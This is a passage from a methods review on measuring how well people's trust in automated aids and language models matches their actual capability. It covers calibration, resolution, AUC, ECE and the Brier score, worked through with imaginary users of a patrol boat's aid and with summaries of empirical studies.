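Mean trust was 45.8%, and the classifier's overall success rate was 50%. If the trust slider is comparable with a success rate, the signed gap is only −4 points, and the group seems well calibrated. The absolute gap depends on what counts as capability. The four mean trust ratings are off by 16 points on average if capability is the overall success rate, and by 34 points if it is the outcome in each case (100% for a correct label, 0% for an incorrect one).

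Participants were instructed to rate their trust in the classifier over the whole experiment, which favoured using the overall rate. Yet mean trust was 48 points higher after a clearly correct label than after a clearly incorrect one. Participants' opinion of the latest label seems to have strongly affected a rating meant for the classifier in general. An assessor who asks about general trust after every case should expect this, and might do better to ask less often.

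Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared trust with several benchmarks. They showed 418 people in the UK a classifier's predictions about skin lesions, each with a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases and rated each prediction's trustworthiness and accuracy, as well as their own trust in it. The benchmarks included the classifier's general accuracy, its accuracy on the cases each person saw, its precision (the share of lesions it called malignant that were malignant) and its recall (the share of malignant lesions it found).

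Trust in individual predictions averaged 70% and came closest to the accuracy participants had experienced. Scores on a general trust questionnaire came closest to recall. The researchers suspect that these matches may be coincidental, and that seems right. With several benchmarks and several measures of trust, some pair is likely to agree even if no participant was tracking the system's performance. An assessor should therefore choose the benchmark before seeing the data.

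Their participants also barely distinguished the three ratings, which had correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. This gives some support for using estimates of accuracy in place of trust ratings, at least when people with no special training judge single cases.

A gap between trust and capability can vary because trust varies or because capability does, so variation in the gap doesn't show that people noticed how capable the automation was. Ventura and colleagues also found that the set of cases a person saw explained about 6% of the variation in trust, but on average 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and the benchmarks. They took the difference as a sign that participants had noticed how good the predictions were. But if everyone answered 75% regardless of the set, the gap would be +15 for a set in which the classifier was right 60% of the time and −10 for one in which it was right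 85% of the time. The set would then explain all the variation in the gap, although nobody had noticed the difference in performance. If trust had followed performance closely, the set would have explained very little of that variation.

### Whether well-calibrated users perform better

Researchers usually care about calibration because they expect it to improve performance. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, tested that expectation with 155 students who did an X-ray screening task with an automated aid. The aid was right 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the time in successive blocks, either in that order or in reverse.

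The study measured calibration in three ways. Perceptual accuracy was how close a student's estimate of the aid's reliability was to its true reliability at a given time. Perceptual sensitivity was how much those estimates changed as the aid improved or got worse, and trust sensitivity was how much trust itself changed. Only perceptual accuracy is a gap in the sense used above. The two sensitivity measures are closer to resolution because they concern differences between levels of reliability.

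Students who were aware that the aid was getting better or worse were better calibrated on all three measures. Once the researchers accounted for awareness of this trend, awareness of the type of error the aid made did not further predict calibration. But awareness of the trend and sensitivity to it are nearly the same thing, since a student who knows that the aid is improving will naturally give rising estimates of its reliability. The first result therefore doesn't show that telling students about the trend would have had the same effect.

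Calibration was only weakly related to how well the students performed. Of the three measures, only perceptual accuracy was significantly related to performance on the screening task and to detecting the aid's failures. Together, the three measures explained 9% of the variation in performance and 4% of the variation in failure detection, equivalent to correlations of about 0.30 and 0.20.

### Why the link was so weak

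Weak measurement could account for some of this. Random error in either of two measures reduces the correlation between them:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of measure 1 × consistency of measure 2)*

Consistency here runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a measure with no random error. If the calibration measure had a consistency of 0.5 and the performance measure 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.30. Sensitivity scores are especially vulnerable to this weakening because they depend on differences between ratings, each with its own error. That could be why perceptual accuracy was the only measure that predicted anything.

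The narrow range of reliability probably mattered more. A student who noticed no change and estimated the aid's reliability at 87.5% in every block would have had a mean absolute gap of only 5 points, so noticing the changes could have improved calibration only slightly. Adjacent blocks were also hard to distinguish because their reliability differed by only 5 points.

There is a further reason to expect a weak link, which would apply even with perfect measures. Consider a task with two possible answers, where the user is right in a proportion *p* of cases alone and the aid is right in a proportion *r*, with independent errors. When they disagree, the user switches to the aid's answer in a proportion *s* of cases, without being able to tell its good advice from its bad. Switching gains a correct answer when only the aid was right and loses one when only the user was right, so final accuracy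 is

*p + s × [(1 − p)r − p(1 − r)] = p + s × (r − p)*

Final accuracy rises with *s* whenever the aid is more accurate than the user. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone should therefore follow an 80% accurate aid and a 95% accurate aid in the same way. Underestimating the better aid's accuracy by 15 points would not lower this person's final accuracy. An error in trust affects performance only if it changes what the user does, which in this simple case means misjudging whether the aid is more accurate than the user.

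The same reasoning helps explain why the link with failure detection is even weaker. A screener who knows that an aid misjudges one image in ten still does not know which one. To find it, the screener has to look at the images, and skill at reading X-rays is likely to help more than an accurate estimate of the aid's error rate.

### Trust, reliance and capability in the same study

Experiments that measure capability, trust and behaviour together can show whether people's behaviour follows capability because of their trust or for some other reason. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues varied reliability over a much wider range than Merritt and colleagues did. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange, with an aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.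 Trust fell in both groups, even though one group's aid was improving. Participants' accuracy still rose and fell with the aid's reliability, which suggested that they were using its advice regardless of how much they said they trusted it.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) recorded how often people switched to the aid's answer after first giving a different one, because the first experiment did not measure reliance directly. Among the 80 participants analysed, trust did not change significantly in either group, although the aid's reliability changed by 50 points. Any gap between trust and capability must therefore have changed a great deal from the first block to the last.

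Final accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but that alone doesn't show that people adjusted their reliance. By the formula above, someone who is right 65% of the time alone and switches in half of all disagreements would be right 57.5% of the time with a 50% aid and 82.5% of the time with a perfect one. The rate of switching is more relevant evidence, and it tended to rise in one group and fall in the other. The two trends differed significantly, although neither was significant by itself. This is modest evidence that people relied more on the aid when it was more reliable, without trusting it more.

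They may have done this by judging each case separately. People who keep their own answer when an image looks clearly blue will reject more advice from an aid that is often wrong, even if they have no view of its overall reliability. The image classifier experiment shows this kind of checking more plainly. Participants kept 87% of the correct labels on clear images and only 7% of the incorrect ones. On blurred images, where checking was harder, they kept 31% of the incorrect labels. Image clarity affected their reliance far more than their average trust could have.

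Some evidence links reliance to people's beliefs about the aid. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (2021) describes a computer model of how people learn from past experience when they use an automated assistant to search drone images. The model closely matched people's decisions about when to rely on the assistant, and its estimate of the assistant's reliability resembled their ratings. Beliefs about reliability and decisions to rely can thus both come from the same experience, at least in that task.

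Trust can also be linked to performance without any link to calibration. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people decided whether pairs of faces matched, helped by a system that was right 95% of the time. The more their trust in the system exceeded their confidence in themselves, the more they tended to gain from its help, with a correlation of 0.32. Being more willing to follow an aid this accurate is nearly always an advantage, so the result supports high trust in a good system but doesn't show whether trust needs to be precise. Even the participants who trusted the system performed worse with its help than the system did alone.

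*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned experiment that would measure trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales. It reports no results. About 100 Americans would play a game in which they sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work to a robot called Otto. Otto always sorts correctly but reaches only 20%, 50% or 80% of pieces in time, depending on the round. The game would record how much work players delegate and would stop every 20 pieces for them to report how much they trust Otto and themselves.

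The range of capability is far wider than in Merritt and colleagues' study, and each player would work with Otto at all three levels in random order. Assessors could borrow both features. For the analysis, Goroza and colleagues propose a "Calibration Ratio" to relate trust to reliance, but they give no formula for it. If it is one divided by the other, a player who reports 60% trust and delegates 60% of the work would get a ratio of 1 whether Otto was excellent or nearly useless. A ratio of trust to capability would at least include Otto's performance, but the same gap would give different ratios at different levels of capability. Overtrust by 10 points gives a ratio of 1.5 when capability is 20% and about 1.13 when it is 80%.

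In this game, it is also hard to judge whether delegation matches Otto's capability. The researchers plan to set the belt speed so that each player can sort 80% of the pieces alone. If players miss the rest only for lack of time, they score best by giving Otto 20% of the work in every round. Delegating less leaves some pieces unsorted that Otto might have caught, and delegating more gives Otto pieces that the player would have sorted without fail. A player who delegated more as Otto improved would seem well calibrated but would score worse than one who kept delegating 20%. Testing whether calibration improves performance requires a task where the best amount of reliance changes with capability, for example one with an aid that is sometimes better than its user and sometimes worse.

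## Measuring resolution

Users A and C have the same signed gap (zero) and the same mean absolute gap (15 points), but C knows more about the patrol boat's aid. C expects detection to work better than routing, while A expects the same of both. To capture this difference, an assessor has to look at how trust varies with capability, which the average gap between trust and capability does not show.

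Lee and See defined resolution in words, and researchers have since measured it in at least three ways: the slope of trust on capability, the correlation between the two, and the AUC, which compares trust in right and wrong outputs. These measures can give conflicting results for the same person.

### The slope of trust on capability

The slope is the average change in trust for each point of change in capability. If *c̄* is mean capability and *T̄* is a user's mean trust, then

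*slope = Σ(c − c̄)(T − T̄) / Σ(c − c̄)²*

The aid's mean success rate is 75%, and its rates for detection in clear weather, detection in fog, routing in clear weather and routing in fog differ from that mean by +20, 0, +10 and −30 points. User C's trust differs from C's own mean by +10, +10, −10 and −10 points, so C's slope is

*(200 + 0 − 100 + 300) / (400 + 0 + 100 + 900) = 400 / 1400 = 0.29*

On average, User C's trust changes by about 3 points when capability changes by 10. User A's slope is 0 because A's trust never changes. User B's slope is 1 even though B underestimates the aid everywhere, because a constant error does not affect the slope.

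In Lee and See's figure, a slope of 1 is as steep as the diagonal and a slope of 0 is a flat line. A slope well above 1 means that the person overreacts to changes in capability. For example, someone whose trust falls by 40 points when capability falls by 20 has a slope of 2. An assessor should therefore look for slopes near 1 rather than the highest ones.

An assessor can compare a slope with 1 only if trust and capability are measured in the same unit. If users rate trust on a questionnaire, the assessor can still compare one group's slope with another's. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people gave a more reliable aid a mean trust rating of 3.14 and a less reliable one 2.30. This difference did not depend on how transparent the advice was, so the experiment provided no evidence that transparency improved resolution. However,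 the ratings cannot show whether a difference of 0.84 was too small for the difference in reliability.

Researchers can calculate a slope for reliance in the same way. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model, a program that generates text in reply to what people write. For some participants the model consistently argued for the right answer, and for others it consistently argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. The slope is

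*(67 − 21) / (100 − 0) = 0.46*

Without this feedback, the helpful model persuaded people 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, which gives a slope of −0.10. Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive here. Students who had answered the questions earlier without help got only 47% right, so participants probably had little besides feedback to help them judge the advice. Each participant received advice from only one kind of model, so these slopes describe groups and can't show which individuals failed to adjust.

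### Correlation

The correlation measures how closely a user's trust follows a straight line when plotted against capability. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is 1 whenever the points lie exactly on a rising line, however shallow. It is related to the slope by

*slope = correlation × (spread of trust / spread of capability)*

where spread means standard deviation.

Two more imaginary users of the patrol boat's aid show how much the measures can differ. User D expects detection to succeed 84% of the time in clear weather and 80% in fog, and routing to succeed 82% of the time in clear weather and 74% in fog. Plotted against the aid's actual success rates, these estimates lie exactly on a line, so the correlation is 1. But they span only 10 percentage points, while the aid's success rates span 50, so the slope is 0.2.

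User E knows that fog matters but overestimates its effect and reverses the difference between the two functions. E expects routing to succeed 95% of the time in clear weather and 35% in fog, and detection to succeed 75% and 15% of the time. E's slope is exactly 1, the same as B's, because the two errors happen to cancel out, but the correlation is only 0.59.

A correlation can be calculated even when trust and capability are measured in different units, which makes it convenient for questionnaire scores. For the same reason, it cannot show that D's trust varies far too little. It is also undefined for user A, because the formula divides by the spread of A's trust, which is zero. An assessor who drops such users from the analysis will overstate the group's resolution, because these users have no resolution.

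### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

Slope and correlation compare trust with a success rate over many cases. The AUC compares trust in individual cases the system got right with trust in cases it got wrong. The assessor takes one case of each kind and checks which the user trusted more.

Suppose the aid correctly proposes a course in clear weather and, on another day, misses a vessel in fog. User B had 75% trust in the first output and 65% in the second, so B ordered the pair correctly and scores 1. User C had 65% trust in the first and 85% in the second, and scores 0. User A trusted them equally and scores a half. The AUC is the average score over all such pairs:

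*AUC = (pairs ordered correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs*

A perfect score is 1, and someone who guesses scores about 0.5. The half credit for ties matters when users choose round numbers. Without it, A would score 0 and seem systematically wrong.

If each combination of function and weather occurs 100 times, the aid is right in 300 cases and wrong in 100, which makes 30,000 pairs. The five users score as follows.

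| User | Pattern of trust | Slope | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The same in everything | 0 | undefined | 0.50 |
| B | Right differences, but 10 points too low | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| C | Distinguishes functions but not weather | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| D | Right order, but differences far too small | 0.20 | 1 | 0.77 |
| E | Notices fog but ranks the functions wrongly | 1 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

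User B's trust changes exactly as much as capability does, yet B's AUC is well below 1 because B cannot tell from the function and the weather which courses proposed in fog will be bad. Nobody who knows only these two things could score above 0.77. To do better, a user would have to examine individual outputs, for example by comparing a proposed course with the chart.

The AUC depends only on how a user's trust ranks the cases, so B and D score the same. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which someone is 100% confident in every correct answer and 99% confident in every wrong one. This person would have a perfect AUC but would almost never expect an error. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), rescaling the confidence of the language model GPT-4.1 changed its level a lot but its order little. The average fell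 from 97% to 53%, almost exactly the model's accuracy, while the AUC fell only from 0.64 to 0.62.

Some researchers record only whether a user accepts each output. If the user accepts a proportion *H* of the right outputs and *F* of the wrong ones, the AUC is

*½ + (H − F) / 2*

A user who accepts 80% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones scores 0.60. A user who accepts 40% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones is much more cautious but also scores 0.60.

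A confidence measure with an AUC around 0.7 is not much help for avoiding errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) simulates a language model that answers 25% of questions wrongly and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

The right measure depends on what the user has to decide. Suppose users stop relying on the aid whenever they expect it to be right less than 60% of the time. User B would stop using routing in fog, where it fails more than half the time. User D would keep using it, despite a perfect correlation and the same AUC as B. The slope reveals this problem, so it is the best single measure when users choose which functions to use and in which conditions. Evaluators should report the correlation too, because it reveals errors like E's. The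 AUC suits users who accept or reject one output at a time, as when checking a language model's answers.

Researchers use inconsistent names for these measures. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) distinguishes a "discriminatory sense" of calibration, which concerns ranking, from a "frequency sense", and uses the first throughout. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) also measures what it calls calibration by the area under a ROC curve. In contrast, *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) treats users' "sensitivity" and "calibration" as separate. An assessor who reads that a group was well calibrated should therefore check what the researchers calculated.

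### Why some people adjust their trust more than others

*Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso, 2015) is the best-known study of individual differences in resolution. It tested Lee and See's suggestion that people inclined to trust automation adjust their trust better. The 225 participants searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with an aid whose reliability varied. People who expected automation to be trustworthy responded more strongly both when the aid became more reliable and when it became less so. Despite the title's use of "calibration", this finding is about resolution, because it concerns how much trust changes with capability.

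Pop and colleagues traced the difference to how people explained the aid's errors. When they manipulated what participants believed had caused the errors, the difference between the groups disappeared. Vlad Pop's earlier thesis, *Individual differences in the calibration of trust in automation* (2013), reported the same pattern among 176 people and found that those with high expectations tended to blame errors on the situation instead of the aid. The thesis used the same task and number of images, and the two samples may overlap, so the results should not count as independent confirmation.

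Pop and colleagues suggest that looking for external causes of errors helps people learn which tasks and situations the automation handles well. A screener who thinks the aid missed a knife because the bag was cluttered can expect it to do better with tidier bags, while one who concludes that the aid is bad has less reason to trust it again when it improves. But blaming the situation helps only if the situation caused the error. Otherwise, it could lead people to excuse a faulty aid.

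Groups with similar average trust can differ in slope, so comparing only their averages can miss the difference. In *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, younger and older adults did not differ significantly in how much they trusted an automated car overall, but younger adults lowered their trust more when the automation failed.

It is less clear whether an assessor could predict a person's resolution without measuring it. Chung and Yang (2024) used personal characteristics to predict which of several patterns a person's trust would follow over time, and were right for 73.1% of people. The significance of that result depends on how common each pattern was, because if 73% of people followed the same pattern, guessing it for everyone would work equally well.

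### People's confidence in language models' answers

Language models are a difficult case for resolution because their right and wrong answers often read alike. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions.

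The researchers compared people's confidence with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. Participants could not see these figures. In the first set of experiments, participants saw the model's ordinary explanation of its answer. If the model's confidence predicted its accuracy better than the participants' confidence did, the explanation had not conveyed information that was available in the model's probabilities.

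Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they grouped answers by the confidence people had in them and found the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each group. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of the answers are right, the group's difference is 0.30.

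Unlike the mean absolute gap, the ECE groups cases by the user's confidence instead of by function and condition. User A always says 75% and the aid is right 75% of the time, so A's ECE would be zero. A low ECE is therefore not evidence of good resolution, which Steyvers and colleagues measured separately using the AUC.

| Model | Whose confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's | 0.104 | 0.751 |
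| | People's, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | The model's | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | People's, ordinary explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | The model's | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| | People's, ordinary explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between people's calibration and the model's the "calibration gap", and the corresponding difference in AUC the "discrimination gap". With ordinary explanations, the discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models, and people did only a little better than guessing. The calibration gap was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, whose accuracy people overestimated, but only 0.024 for GPT-4o mini. People's confidence in GPT-4o mini was almost as well calibrated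 as the model's own, but they were much worse than the model at telling which answers were right.

In the second set of experiments, the models' explanations varied in length and opened with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure of the answer. Participants' confidence rose with both the certainty of the wording and the length of the explanation. They were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they read long explanations (AUC 0.54) than when they read only the answer and a phrase about certainty (0.57).

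The "matched wording" figures in the table come from a simulation using these data. Each participant saw some wording that matched the model's confidence and some that did not. The simulation kept only the estimates given for matching wording, such as "not sure" when the model's confidence was low. People's AUC rose enough to close between a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap, and ECE fell for all three models.

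The simulation probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good ECE and AUC scores on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 instead of 0.694, but still better than 0.589. A further experiment with 81 people and differently written explanations gave similar results. But nobody in these experiments used a model whose wording always matched its confidence, and people might respond differently to such a model.

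Better discrimination did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answers, and these were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most participants did not know enough to replace an answer they doubted. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. To benefit from good resolution, a user needs another source of answers, such as a reference book or a colleague.

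The three models date from 2022 to 2024. Newer ones make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so the exact figures are out of date. Later studies have tested related questions on other models but are not direct replications. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their mean confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

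*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used a newer model, DeepSeek R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. High school graduates saw eight science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them, four with right answers and four with wrong ones. Each person saw the answers either alone or with one of four kinds of explanation.

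| What people saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4 | 54.2 | 0.53 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 0.58 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 0.58 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 0.60 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 0.60 |

The AUCs here follow from the acceptance rates. People who saw the full reasoning distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments for and against. They accepted more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more wrong ones. The figures therefore do not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the arguments for and against improved discrimination. Those arguments did lead people to accept the fewest wrong answers, which matters most if such errors are serious. But with 25 people in each group, each acceptance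 rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even this advantage is uncertain.

People can learn to use a model's stated confidence if they get feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI system was right about which colour of dot was most common in an animation. The colours were equally common, so only the system's stated confidence was useful. Participants learned after each of 50 trials whether they had judged correctly. When higher confidence meant higher accuracy, their AUC rose from 0.62 in the first ten trials to 0.86 in the last ten.

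For another group, the system was more often right when it reported *low* confidence. These participants believed the misleading confidence reports at first, so they began with an AUC of about 0.42, which is worse than guessing. They reached 0.69 by the end, but 44% of them never learned the pattern. Li and Steyvers also estimated a slope for each person, relating the accuracy they expected to the system's stated confidence. In this group a steep positive slope was a mistake, so the slope measures resolution only if the system's stated confidence rises with its actual accuracy.

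### How many levels, ratings and cases an assessor needs

The range of capability in a study strongly affects the correlation. Suppose a user's trust follows capability with a slope of 1, but individual estimates scatter randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected correlation is roughly

*spread of capability / √(spread of capability² + 10²)*

The success rates of the patrol boat's aid run from 45% to 95%, with a spread of 18.7 points, and the correlation is 0.88. If the rates were instead 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, as in Merritt and colleagues' experiment, the spread would be 5.6 points and the correlation 0.49, even though the user would be just as good at judging capability. An assessor should therefore not compare correlations from studies with different ranges of success rates.

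The narrower range does not change the average slope, but it makes each estimate of the slope less certain. With *n* independent ratings at each level, the standard error of this user's slope is

*10 / √(n × Σ(c − c̄)²)*

A standard error of 0.2 is enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 0.3 fairly reliably. A study needs two ratings at each of the patrol boat's four levels to get a standard error that small, but 20 at each of the four levels between 80% and 95%.

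Collecting half the ratings at the lowest level of capability and half at the highest gives the most precise slope. But two levels cannot reveal a threshold below which trust collapses, so four to six levels are a reasonable compromise. They should cover the range that users will meet at work, because someone who can tell a perfect aid from a useless one may not be able to tell 85% capability from 95%.

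*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* has a design that assessors could adapt. Participants worked with an aid at six levels of reliability, from 50% to 100%, for 50 trials each. They rated their trust every ten trials, giving 30 ratings per person. If the ratings were independent and had a standard deviation of 10 points around the fitted line, the standard error of a person's slope would be about 0.11. In practice it would be larger, because a person's successive ratings tend to be similar. Reliability rose or fell steadily in the study, so assessors should vary the order.

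Users also need enough trials at each level to notice that capability has changed. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* examines whether 60 people noticed an aid losing 5 or 10 points of reliability without warning, over windows of 20 to 100 trials. Chance can easily hide a drop from 90% to 80% when a user sees only 20 trials at each level. With 100 at each, the difference between the observed success rates will typically vary by about 5 points by chance, so a drop of 10 points will usually show, but a drop from 90% to 85% would still be hard to notice.

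Errors in measuring capability make users seem to have worse resolution than they do. If the assessor estimates each of the patrol boat's four success rates from 20 cases, a user with a true slope of 1 will appear to have a slope of about 0.8 on average. Random errors in the trust ratings lower the correlation but do not bias the slope in this way.

Estimating the AUC takes many more cases than estimating the slope takes ratings, because each case is only right or wrong. Quadrupling the number of cases roughly halves the AUC's margin of error. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the intervals for a set of 164 answers were about eight times as wide as those for a set of 10,541, and too wide to rank the methods being compared. For a user with a true AUC of 0.70, a test with 20 right and 20 wrong outputs would typically give a 95% interval from 0.54 to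 0.86. With 100 of each, the interval would run from about 0.63 to 0.77. Steyvers and colleagues could compare group averages with 40 questions per person, but that is too few for an assessor to decide which individuals need training.

Very short tests may give some people no AUC, because the measure needs at least one right and one wrong answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) used the AUC to relate people's confidence to whether their own answers were correct, in a test with six questions. In one group, 64 of the 146 people had answers that were all right or all wrong. The same happens when an aid is very reliable, since one that is right 95% of the time will make only about two errors in 40 cases.

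An assessor can solve this problem by including extra failures in the test. The AUC will be the same on average if these are a random sample of the aid's failures and users judge each case as they normally would. Choosing cases by difficulty or confidence can change it. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions evenly across GPT-4o mini's levels of confidence, which lowered the model's own AUC from 0.85 to 0.78 and its accuracy from 85% to 63%. A user who correctly expected 85% accuracy in ordinary use would have seemed to overtrust the model by 22 points. The assessor should therefore measure calibration on a separate set of cases that reflects normal use.

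## Why good average calibration can hide poor resolution

A user's mean trust can equal the automation's mean capability without helping the user decide when to rely on it. Users A and C both have a signed gap of zero, yet both expect the patrol boat's aid to succeed more often than not at routing in fog, where it usually fails. User B, whose average is wrong, is the only one of the three who expects it to fail there. The signed gap misses this because it compares only the two averages, not how trust and capability vary around them.

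### Splitting the squared gap

The mean of a set of squared numbers equals the square of their mean plus their variance. Applied to the gap *g = T − c*, this gives

*mean of g² = (T̄ − c̄)² + variance of g*

The variance of a difference depends on the spread of each quantity and on the correlation between them. If *s_T* and *s_c* are the standard deviations of trust and capability over the four combinations of function and weather, and *r* is their correlation, then

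*variance of g = s_T² + s_c² − 2 r s_T s_c = (s_T − s_c)² + 2 s_T s_c (1 − r)*

The mean squared gap is therefore the sum of three parts:

*mean squared gap = (T̄ − c̄)² + (s_T − s_c)² + 2 s_T s_c (1 − r)*

The first part is the square of the signed gap. The second is large when trust varies much less or much more than capability. The third is large when trust varies but does not follow capability. The parts for the five users of the patrol boat's aid are as follows, in squared percentage points.

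| User | Wrong average | Wrong spread | Imperfect correlation | Mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 350 | 0 | 350 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 0 | 76 | 174 | 250 |
| D | 25 | 224 | 0 | 249 |
| E | 400 | 167 | 483 | 1,050 |

All of user A's error comes from missing resolution. A's trust does not vary, so the second part of the error equals the whole variance of capability, and the third part is zero even though the correlation is undefined. All of user B's error comes from the wrong average level of trust. An assessor who looks only at averages sees only the first column, and so finds all of B's error but none of A's or C's.

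Researchers in several other fields use the same identity to compare a model's output with measurements. Kobayashi and Salam (2000), in *Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components*, recommended it over the usual correlation and regression line, partly because its parts add up to the total. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, applied it to models of river flow and warned that many combinations of the three parts give the same total. For example, the totals for users C and D differ by only one point, even though C does not know that fog matters and D ranks all four combinations correctly but barely varies the estimates.

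The mean squared gap can also fall without the user learning where the aid is weak. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in neural network training. The squared error often keeps falling after the correlation has stopped improving, because the network is still adjusting the mean and spread of its predictions. The same could happen in a training course. If an instructor told user E that the aid is 20 points better than E thinks, E's mean squared gap would fall from 1,050 to 650, but E would still believe that routing works better than detection, and the correlation would still be 0.59.

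The second part is not always a separate fault that a user should correct. User C's trust has a spread of 10 points and capability has a spread of 18.7, but widening C's estimates would increase the error. If C kept the same beliefs about the two functions but said 95% for detection and 55% for routing, the spread of C's trust would be 20 points, close to that of capability, but the mean squared gap would rise from 250 to 350, the same as A's. Gupta and colleagues showed why. When the correlation is below 1, the squared error is smallest if the estimates have a spread of *r × s_c*, which for C is 0.53 × 18.7, or 10 points. C's estimates already vary by the right amount for someone who knows about the functions but not about the weather, so C has to learn about fog to do better.

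### The Brier score and Murphy's decomposition

To calculate the squared gap, the assessor must know the success rate in every combination. For the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, the assessor needs only a record of whether each output was right. The user's trust is expressed as a probability, such as 0.65, and the outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the mean squared difference between the two, so lower is better. When user B's trust in detection in fog is 0.65, the squared difference is (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12 for a correct detection and 0.65² = 0.42 for an incorrect one.

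Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the score into three terms in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). To calculate them, the assessor groups together all the cases in which the user stated the same level of trust:

*Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty*

*miscalibration = Σ n_k (t_k − o_k)² / N*

*resolution = Σ n_k (o_k − ō)² / N*

*uncertainty = ō (1 − ō)*

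Here *t_k* is the trust stated in group *k*, *n_k* is the number of cases in the group, *o_k* is the share of those cases that the aid got right, *ō* is the aid's overall success rate and *N* is the total number of cases. Meteorologists call the first term "reliability". The name is confusing because a high value is bad and because automation researchers use the same word for a system's success rate.

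User C states a trust of 0.85 for detections and 0.65 for routing decisions. The aid gets 85% of detections right overall (95% in clear weather and 75% in fog) and 65% of routing decisions, so C's miscalibration is zero. C's resolution is 0.01, the mean squared distance of 0.85 and 0.65 from the aid's overall accuracy of 0.75. The same calculation gives these results for all five users.

| User | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
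|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| B | 0.0100 | 0.0350 | 0.1875 | 0.1625 |
| C | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.1875 | 0.1775 |
| D | 0.0249 | 0.0350 | 0.1875 | 0.1774 |
| E | 0.1050 | 0.0350 | 0.1875 | 0.2575 |

Of the first three users, only B is miscalibrated, yet B has the best score. Being 10 points too low everywhere worsens B's score by 0.01, but knowing where the aid is strong and weak improves it by 0.035.

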